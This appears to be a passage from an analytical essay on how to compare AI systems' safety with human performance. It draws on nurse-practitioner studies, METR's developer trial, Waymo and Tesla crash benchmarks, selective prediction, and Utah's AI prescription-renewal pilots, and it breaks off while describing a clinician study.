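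Chan and Chen got the last column by comparing patients who came to the same department at similar times of the day, week and year, but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. There were none on 38% of days, one on 47%, and two or more on the rest. Each additional nurse practitioner raised a patient's chance of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points and lengthened the average visit by about 2%. That 2% must come entirely from the patients who saw a nurse practitioner because an additional one was on duty, so the effect on them must be about 2% divided by 0.186, or 11%.

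The middle column suggests that matched cohorts can mislead. Chan and Chen adjusted for age, sex, race, marital status, 31 long-term conditions, vital signs, earlier visits and the diagnosis. This reduced the nurse practitioners' apparent cost advantage from 30% to 10%, but still made them look cheaper when they in fact cost more. A cohort matched on the same records would probably have had the same problem, and few AI services have records as good as these.

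Another explanation is that the adjusted estimates cover all patients, while the rota estimates cover only those whose treatment depended on the rota. When Chan and Chen reweighted their sample to resemble the second group, the adjusted estimates still had the wrong sign.

The rota estimates depend on four assumptions, which Chan and Chen checked as far as the data allowed.

| Assumption | What it means here | Evidence |
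|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The rota changes who treats the patient | Each additional nurse practitioner raised the chance of seeing one by 18.6 points |
| Independence | Patients are no sicker or healthier on days with more nurse practitioners | Managers set rotas months ahead, and patients' age, illnesses and predicted risk of death hardly varied with them |
| Exclusion | The rota affects patients only through who treats them | Allowing for patient numbers, staffing and waiting times did not change the results |
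| Monotonicity | No patient would see a nurse practitioner on a day with few of them but a physician on a day with many | More nurse practitioners meant a higher chance of seeing one in every group of patients examined |

No test can prove exclusion. Departments had about a third of a physician fewer for each additional nurse practitioner, so physicians might have been busier and done worse on days with more nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen found no sign of this among patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before the nurse practitioners' shifts usually began, and whose visits overlapped with those shifts.

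The method also loses a lot of precision. For deaths within 30 days, the confidence interval ran from 0.34 percentage points lower to 0.11 points higher with nurse practitioners. Only about 1.25% of patients died within that time, so even 1.1 million visits were not enough to rule out an important difference in either direction.

The patients whose treatment depended on the rota were healthier than average, with 3.3 long-term illnesses compared with 4.0 among those who would have seen a physician regardless of the rota. The extra cost of nurse practitioners rose with the difficulty of the case, from 7% in the second-simplest quarter of cases to 12% in the most complex quarter and 25% for the most severe conditions. Productivity also varied widely within each profession. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, so the result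 of comparing an AI with "doctors" may depend heavily on which doctors are included.

Earlier randomised trials mostly found no difference between the two professions. Chan and Chen point out that these trials were small, sometimes with fewer than ten clinicians of each kind, and that most followed patients for a year or less. Random assignment can't make up for a sample too small to detect a difference. Many of the trials also took place in primary care, where the gap may really be smaller.

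Some hospitals already assign patients almost at random. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese (2026) studied a large public hospital whose emergency department assigned patients this way to permanent or contracted doctors. The contracted doctors worked 35% slower and spent 8% more on tests and treatments, without better outcomes. The researchers attribute the gap to employment status rather than to the kind of doctor who takes contract work, partly because permanent staff did unpaid overtime to help their fellow employees. An AI could likewise look better or worse depending on the working conditions of the people it is compared with.

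### Outages as a natural experiment

For an AI service, unplanned outages might serve as a natural experiment. Suppose the AI normally starts 80% of eligible requests, and doctors handle all of them when it is down. If 1.08% of patients come to harm after requests on normal days and 1.00% after requests on outage days, the difference is 0.08 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.8 shows that the AI adds 0.10 percentage points to the risk of harm for patients whose requests it would normally start.

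The weak point is the exclusion assumption, which is that an outage affects harm only by moving requests from the AI to doctors. During an outage, doctors also have five times as many requests as usual. If the rush raises the harm rate on those days to 1.20%, the same calculation gives −0.15 points, and a harmful AI looks safer than doctors. Evaluators could limit the comparison to short outages or to clinics that bring in extra staff.

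The length of the doctors' queue would be a worse instrument. A long queue pushes patients towards the AI, but it also delays the people who stay in it, and queues may be longest in winter, when more patients are ill.

### Developers who withheld their tasks

Random assignment balances only the cases that enter a trial, and only if they stay to the end. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran into both problems in a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a new round in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In that round, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten returning developers and 4% less among the new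 ones, but both results could be due to chance.

By then, many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers refuse. The comparison was still fair for the tasks developers submitted, but those were the ones where they expected AI to help least.

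Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. This is a more serious fault because it happened after random assignment. If each group has ten tasks, half taking two hours without AI and half taking ten, and AI halves the time for all of them, the averages are three hours with AI and six without. If developers then abandon four of the five long tasks in the group without AI, that group's average drops to 3.3 hours, and the saving appears to be 10% instead of 50%.

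METR concluded that its results probably understate the benefit and are only very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, suggests how much selection could matter. It puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speedup, but gets 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high speedups.

METR's trial measured speed, but a trial of an AI pathway's safety could have the same problems. If clinic staff choose which eligible requests to enter, they may hold back the patients they worry about, and the trial will test the AI on the easiest cases. Patients assigned to a doctor may also tire of waiting and renew their prescriptions elsewhere.

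METR is considering changes including higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It expects assignment by developer to increase refusals, since a developer could have to work without AI for the whole study. A clinic can prevent withheld cases more easily, because its software can automatically enter every eligible request from a consenting patient into the lottery. If patients leave, evaluators can follow them through hospital records and count any harm under the pathway they were assigned.

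## What happens to self-driving crash rates when roads and conditions are matched?

Nobody randomly assigns car journeys to AI or human drivers, so researchers have to compare journeys that differ in much more than the driver. Developers decide on which roads, in what weather and at what hours their systems may drive. These conditions, called the operational design domain, work like eligibility screening in a clinic, except that the approved roads may be either harder or easier than average.

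### Which conditions favour the AI?

The direction of the bias depends on the kind of system. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in certain cities with no human driver aboard. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but a human driver stays responsible and can switch it off at any moment.

| Feature of the AI's driving | Effect when compared with the national human crash rate |
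|---|---|
| Drivers use an assistance system mostly on motorways | AI looks safer, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile |
| Drivers switch the system off when driving gets hard | AI looks safer |
| The system avoids snow and storms | AI looks safer |
| The cars are newer than average | AI looks safer |
| Robotaxis make some trips empty | AI looks safer, if the rate counts injuries |
| Robotaxis keep to dense city streets | AI looks more dangerous |
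| Robotaxis do more of their driving late at night | AI looks more dangerous |
| The company reports scrapes that people would not | AI looks more dangerous |

The age of the cars affects the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human-driven cars in general and 86% fewer than recent human-driven models. For bodily-injury claims, the figures were 92% and 90%. These percentages imply that recent models had roughly 15% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car. An AI that drove no better than people could therefore look safer because its car was newer.

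The effect of drivers switching off the automation is harder to measure. When a driver takes over before a confusing junction, the most dangerous half-mile of the trip counts as human driving. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), limits this problem by requiring a crash report if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This is similar to attributing harm to the pathway where a case began, but it does not account for junctions that drivers never let the system attempt.

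### Tesla's comparison with the average driver

Tesla claims one crash for every 5.3 million miles with FSD, a figure that The Next Web notes is self-reported and covers only supervised driving. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), the company puts the US average at one major collision per 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times as safe. But Teslas driven by hand, with safety features such as automatic braking on, go about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, and FSD goes only about 2.4 times as far as that. The rest of the gap between FSD and the US average comes from the cars, their owners and the way Tesla counts collisions.

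Tesla says the most direct comparison for FSD is with its manually driven cars, but people may use FSD on easier roads. The company's baseline is one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. Suppose an assistance system has no effect on safety, and 90% of the miles driven with it are on highways, compared with 40% of manual miles. Suppose also that its users are mostly middle-aged and would crash 10% less than other drivers on any road. At the baseline rates, the system's crash rate would be 51% lower than the manual rate. Adjusting for road type would reduce the difference to 10%, and adjusting for age as well would reduce it to zero.

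In work dating from 2021, the transport researcher Noah Goodall made these two adjustments to Tesla's figures for Autopilot, its older system, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. He examined the company's statistics again in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023).

Tesla now separates its results by road class. In *Article 39*, it claims 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, across all road classes. Comparing within a road class is much better than comparing with the national average, but each class still contains easy and hard miles. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the highway baseline may mix motorways with rural state routes, and that Tesla publishes too little for anyone to tell. He argues that the possible error exceeds any advantage Tesla claims for FSD. His complaint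 about the missing detail is sound, but his estimate of the error is probably too high because it combines collision rates with death rates, which also depend on speed.

The same problem affects Tesla's European results. EVwire's *Europe* (2026) reports the company's claim that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres. FSD drove 41.9 million of those kilometres (64%) on highways, without a collision. Unless manual drivers also did 64% of their driving on highways, the overall ratio partly reflects the difference in roads.

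Tesla's robotaxis in Austin appear to crash about four times as often as human drivers, but the comparison may make them look worse than they are. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla puts human drivers at one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The gap is too large to be chance, even with 14 crashes. But city driving may explain part of it, and the crashes a company must report may include contacts that Tesla's count of minor collisions leaves out. The figures are a reason for concern, but they don't measure how much worse the robotaxis drive.

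### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo compares how often its cars crash with its researchers' estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

Scanlon and colleagues (2024) first collect police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them.

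The second step, by Chen and colleagues, adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. The citywide human rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8

A robotaxi service with 3.0 crashes per million miles would look slightly worse than the city's drivers but would have 38% fewer crashes than people driving on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment with small map squares instead of two districts. It can't adjust for time of day because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

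The third step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so this step divides the recorded number by 0.68, making it 1.47 times as high. Without this correction, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. Waymo concedes that under-reporting may vary between cities and that it has no confidence interval for the national estimate.

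Finally, outcomes must be recorded in the same way for automated cars and human drivers. Waymo uses crashes that injure anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes in which police record a serious injury or death. It does not correct the last two for under-reporting of human drivers' crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse. Other outcomes that seem objective can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all US operators of automated cars and found that only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. Operators tow an automated car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made backing crashes seem ten times as common, relative to other crashes, for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle,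 no backing crashes by automated cars remained.

Both rates must also use the same unit. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

### Waymo's latest results

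The next table gives the company's own figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The intervals are based on the crash counts implied by those figures (about 3, 80 and 183) and don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
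| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The result in the first row is the most easily changed. Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. If six more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 84%, which is still large.

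*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) has the latest peer-reviewed results, which cover 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the reductions as 85% for suspected serious injuries, 92% for pedestrian crashes and 96% for crashes at intersections. At the human rate in the table, people would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance. The 85% must therefore be based on about two Waymo crashes, so few that the true reduction could have been less than 50%. Later mileage has made the estimate much more precise, but the new figures have not been peer reviewed.

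### What an independent count found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed minor crashes from the AI side instead of adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human side. To do this, they read the account of every crash and asked whether, leaving aside the cost of damaged sensors, a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

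They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes, including 64 that Waymo's cars had while driverless. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The choice of human rate changes the result, as a few alternatives show.

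| Human rate compared with Waymo's 1.28 | Per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| All US crashes, 2022 (wrong unit) | 1.9 | 33% |
| All US crashed vehicles, 2022 | 3.3 | 61% |
| Crashed vehicles in the same urban areas, off freeways | 4.06 | 68% |
| The same, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each area | 3.84 | 67% |

Matching roads and cities makes Waymo look better here, because city streets have more crashes per mile than American roads as a whole. The national average is a strict benchmark for a robotaxi but a lenient one for an assistance system that people use mostly on motorways.

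The choice of which crashes to count matters more than any of this. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, about 7.4 per million miles. If Teoh and colleagues had counted them all, Waymo would have seemed to crash over 80% more often than people. They concede that their judgments were subjective, but they treated every "maybe" as a yes. They would have had to count about 200 of the 372 crashes, more than three times as many as they did, for Waymo's rate to match the human one.

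As a check, the researchers looked at whether the reports mentioned the police. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Since the last group is by far the largest, those percentages imply police involvement in about 24% of all the crashes, close to the 22% that the researchers counted. The crashes involving police and the crashes the researchers counted overlap only partly, but the total looks about right.

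Results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks disagree most in San Francisco. The next table compares the human injury-crash rates from the two benchmarks, with Waymo's under-reporting correction applied to both.

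| City | IIHS, per million miles | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, although different people made them from different years of data. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded districts where its cars drive most. If so, the regional average is too low for San Francisco, and the IIHS result there understates Waymo's advantage.

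Waymo's headline claim depends heavily on that number. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and more than half of the human crashes in that calculation come from San Francisco. With the corrected IIHS rates for these four cities, the number prevented would be about 420, and the reduction would be 70% instead of 82%, which is still large. Waymo's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty about the benchmark.

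### Empty cars and other remaining differences

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. For driverless cars with someone aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

Empty cars explain only a small part of the gap in injury crash rates. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and six of those caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

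Critics can also object that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is. That is the right question for a city, but a passenger may want to know how a robotaxi compares with a sober ride-hailing driver in a fairly new car. Chen and Shladover (2024) made a similar comparison in San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. Waymo's driverless cars crashed slightly less often per mile than human-driven Uber cars, while those of Cruise, a rival that has since stopped driverless service, crashed much more often. Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there at the time, so its small advantage is weak evidence. Cruise's result shows that driving in the same city doesn't guarantee a robotaxi a good record.

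Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for anyone to say much about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were twice as safe, they would be expected to have three, but human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by luck. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles and does not report deaths separately. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, the simulation included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that only an AI would cause.

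### Company research and the RAVE checklist

Waymo's employees did much of this research, which is a reason for caution. Waymo points to peer review and to its crash reports, which are federal records anyone can download. It also faces penalties if it hides crashes from the regulator. Waymo is the only source for the mileage figures, and the IIHS study had to rely on them too. But if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be 80%.

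Scanlon and colleagues have also published guidance for such studies, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. They ask researchers to match the human and AI data as closely as the records allow, and to deal with differences in reporting. They also recommend using crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, the measure Tesla prefers. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but the same increase from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

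Waymo describes the checklist as a consensus on best practice that is becoming an international standard. Kusano and colleagues assessed their own paper against it. Since Scanlon led the work on both the checklist and Waymo's benchmarks, a good score does not replace an outside check. The IIHS study better addresses the charge of bias because its researchers chose the crashes and human crash rates themselves.

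A matched comparison is possible only for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other robotaxi companies do not publish the mileage it requires. The missing data also reflect selection, since a company with a poor record has less reason to publish its figures.

### Adjusting a rate or matching individual cases

Waymo's benchmark is a weighted average that estimates how often human drivers would have crashed on the miles Waymo drove. Evaluators in a clinic can similarly weight human results to match the AI's cases. The benchmark adjusts only for city, type of road and location. A matched cohort would control for more by pairing each robotaxi trip with a human trip on the same street, at the same hour and in the same weather, then counting crashes in both groups.

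Clinics can do this because they keep a record of every request, including those that end well. Public road data has no such record of human driving. Police files describe crashes, but uneventful trips appear only as part of an annual total of miles. An evaluator can count the crashes on rainy nights but can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how far people drove on those nights.

Some researchers match the crashes instead. Jang describes a 2024 study in which Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 human crashes. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn and dusk and almost twice as likely when turning. These findings are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they are relative odds from crash records and can't replace a crash rate per mile. The study also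 combined robotaxis with assistance systems, although the two are used on different roads.

For rear-end crashes, Jang uses a method called quasi-induced exposure. It estimates how much a car was in traffic from the number of times other drivers hit it from behind, and compares this with the number of times the car hit someone else from behind. Both kinds of crash happen on the same roads and in the same weather, so differences in conditions largely cancel out, and the method doesn't require mileage data. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23).

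The method would mislead if robotaxis braked so abruptly that other drivers rear-ended them more often. In the IIHS mileage figures, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's low ratio therefore comes from rarely hitting the car in front, not from being rear-ended unusually often.

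## What does a good record on routine cases say about harder cases and the whole service?

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that an AI system and doctors cause harm equally often when they renew prescriptions for stable patients. The AI is then as safe as doctors at the work it now does. Even if the trial was well run, it does not show that the AI would be as safe with frailer patients or riskier drugs, because it included neither. It also does not show that the whole service has become safer, because the researchers did not count harm among the patients whom doctors still handle.

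### Error rates as an AI takes on more cases

Many AI systems can rate their confidence in each answer. In selective prediction, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off and hands over the rest. Coverage is the share of all cases that it decides. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage, but usually also raises the error rate on the cases the AI decides, because the added cases are those it was less sure about. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk–coverage trade-off. A risk–coverage curve shows this error rate at each level of coverage.

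Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests. At 50% coverage the AI makes errors in 0.4% of the cases it decides, and at 90% coverage in 1.6%. That still sounds low, but the number of errors has risen from 20 in 5,000 cases to 144 in 9,000, so the 4,000 added cases contain 124 errors. If c₁ and c₂ are the old and new coverage and r₁ and r₂ the error rates, the error rate among the added cases is

(c₂r₂ − c₁r₁) / (c₂ − c₁) = (0.9 × 1.6% − 0.5 × 0.4%) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 3.1%

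Whether the service should expand the AI's work depends on how often people would err on those same 4,000 cases. The next table adds invented figures for people.

| Requests | Number | Errors by the AI | Errors by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the AI at 50% coverage | 5,000 | 20 (0.4%) | 75 (1.5%) |
| Added at 90% coverage | 4,000 | 124 (3.1%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| All | 9,000 | 144 (1.6%) | 175 (1.9%) |

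At 90% coverage, the AI makes fewer errors than people would on the same 9,000 requests, so it does better even in a fair comparison. But the service as a whole would make fewer errors at 50% coverage. The AI would then make 20 errors and people 100, for a total of 120, which is 24 fewer than at 90%.

The rise can be much steeper in real systems. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested six cut-offs for a neural network that sorts photographs into ten categories. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

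| Coverage | Error rate among all accepted photographs | Error rate among those added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.92% | – |
| 84.7% | 1.49% | 9% |
| 89.7% | 2.61% | 22% |
| 93.2% | 3.80% | 34% |
| 96.0% | 4.86% | 40% |
| 97.8% | 5.72% | 50% |

At the highest coverage, the network misclassified fewer than 6% of all the photographs it accepted, but about half of those added in the last step. A current network would make fewer errors, but its average error rate could still be far below the rate in its least certain cases.

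*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the cut-off. A service can set a maximum error rate and have the AI decide as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases the AI will decide and make as few errors as possible. Both methods use the average error rate over all the cases the AI decides, so neither limits the error rate among those it is least confident about. A safer rule would also leave cases to people at any confidence level where they do better than the AI.

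To draw the curve, evaluators need to know the right decision both for the cases the AI handed over and for those it kept. Doctronic's doctors have reviewed both. If the software records its confidence, the company could estimate how often additional approvals would be wrong before tuning the system to make them.

### Carrying a result to new cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also guarantees an error rate. The user chooses a target error rate, and the software uses examples with known answers to look for the cut-off that meets this target with the most coverage. In their experiments, the guarantee was that the error rate on new cases would stay below the calculated limit with 99.9% probability. It holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that this and similar methods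 control the error rate only for a single target chosen in advance. A company that later decides to tolerate more errors therefore needs a new calculation.

Evaluators can sometimes carry a result over to a different mix of patients by reweighting it. Suppose an AI causes harm in 0.2% of renewals for patients on one medicine and 1.0% for patients on several. In a trial where 80% of patients take one medicine, its harm rate is 0.36%. In a clinic where only 30% do, evaluators would expect

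0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 1.0% = 0.76%

This works if the trial included enough patients of both kinds, and if patients on one medicine face the same risk at the clinic as in the trial. The 0.2% could be too low for the clinic's patients if many of them struggle to understand the AI's questions. The AI and the records it uses must also be the same as in the trial.

Reweighting cannot help with kinds of cases that the trial left out. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add drugs once the system has proved safe. He mentioned diabetes medicines and GLP-1s, a group of drugs for diabetes and obesity, while discussing the injectables that the current list excludes. But thousands of safe renewals of tablets would not show that the AI can safely renew insulin. Patients on insulin may need frequent dose changes, and too much insulin can cause dangerously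 low blood sugar.

The AI's handovers may also work less well for new drugs. The essay *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) cites a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no public evidence that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it can't, an abnormal blood test will not trigger a handover unless the patient mentions it. This matters far more for a drug whose safe dose depends on the test than for an allergy tablet.

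Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks are often overconfident. They recommend reviewing the rules for which cases an AI gets whenever the AI is updated. The same caution should apply when the rules change but the software doesn't. For each new group of drugs or patients, doctors should again check every decision before it takes effect, and evaluators should compare the AI with people on those cases alone.

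### Scope creep in Utah

In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk. But she warns of scope creep, in which people approve one use of AI in medicine and soon accept much more of it than they intended.

By June, when Mello gave this warning, Utah had allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October the state announced three more pilots. In one, August AI will renew about 148 medicines for long-term illnesses, starting with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In another, Nolla Health goes beyond renewals, with software that examines a scan of the patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams or gels, according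 to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

This expansion is fast, but it rests only partly on Doctronic's record. Nolla has its own review, in which a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards. By the rule of three, 100 patients without harm would still be compatible with a harm rate of 3%. That rate may be tolerable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin, but not for a blood thinner.

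August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's more closely. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for stable adults, using data from the same pharmacy network. But the software is different and also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Even a perfect record for Doctronic would show only that such a service can be safe, not that August AI's is. The state plans to use outside evaluators for the new pilots, which should make their results easier to trust.

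Marketplace also reports that Doctronic was in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming. If the AI and the drug list stay the same, results from Utah would be a better guide to how Doctronic performs in those states than to how another company's software performs. Evaluators would still have to adjust for differences in the patients and check that the dispensing records are as complete as Utah's.

### Adding up the whole service

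The harm rate of the whole service depends on both the AI's cases and everyone else's. If c is coverage, then

total harm rate = c × AI's harm rate on the cases it decides + (1 − c) × people's harm rate on the remaining cases

The invented service with 7,000 low-risk and 3,000 high-risk requests shows how the total can move in the opposite direction from the AI's own results.

| Who handles the requests | Harm rate, low-risk requests | Harm rate, high-risk requests | People harmed |
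|---|---|---|---|
| People handle everything | 0.5% | 5.0% | 185 |
| AI handles low-risk requests, and people get worse at the rest | 0.4% | 5.5% | 193 |
| AI handles low-risk requests, and people get better at the rest | 0.7% | 4.0% | 169 |

In the second row, the AI is safer than the staff it replaced, but the service as a whole harms eight more people. The service harms 16 fewer people in the third row, even though the AI is less safe than staff. When the AI handles 70% of cases, a rise of about 0.23 percentage points in the harm rate on staff's cases cancels out each 0.1-point reduction on the AI's cases.

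The AI in Utah seems to cover much less than 70% of all requests. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, or about a quarter, according to a Nonalgorithmic report based on data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. The published 72% was the share of cases in which the AI recommended renewal during the first five months, and presumably left out patients who never reached its assessment. The safety of the whole service therefore depends mainly on what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests. Some of those patients probably got their tablets from a doctor and others may have run out, so evaluators need to follow both groups.

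### Harder work for the doctors

Delegating routine requests to an AI can give doctors more time for difficult ones, but only if managers let them keep the time saved. Suppose a doctor spends 132 minutes on 21 routine requests at two minutes each and nine difficult ones at ten minutes each. If an AI takes the routine requests and the doctor's hours stay the same, each difficult request can have almost 15 minutes. If the clinic cuts the doctor's hours by 70% because the AI now handles 70% of the requests, each difficult request gets less than four and a half minutes. The clinic can cut hours by only about 32% before difficult requests get less time than they did before.

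The hope of better care for difficult cases is reasonable. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that many prescriptions for long-term illness change little, and that renewal requests by email add unpaid work to doctors' heavy administrative load. Fewer requests could leave doctors less tired as well as less hurried. But a day of only difficult cases may be more tiring than a mixed day of the same length.

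Doctors may also lose chances to notice something unrelated to the request. Alan Smith, the chair of Utah's medical board, has said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed (Nonalgorithmic quotes him from an Associated Press report). A man who comes in about his blood pressure tablets may have lost a lot of weight without trying, and his doctor may order tests that find a cancer early. If an AI renews the tablets instead, the renewal may be correct and the cancer may go unnoticed for another six months. Reviewers who check only the renewal would record no error. But patients lose this chance only if their doctor would have seen them, and many doctors renew prescriptions from a queue without seeing the patient.

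### Clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld its answer

Many estimates of total risk assume that people decide the cases an AI hands over to them as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

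The clinicians handled their first three patients without AI. For the next six, a program predicted how likely each condition was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all its predictions, including wrong ones. For the other 134, the software withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

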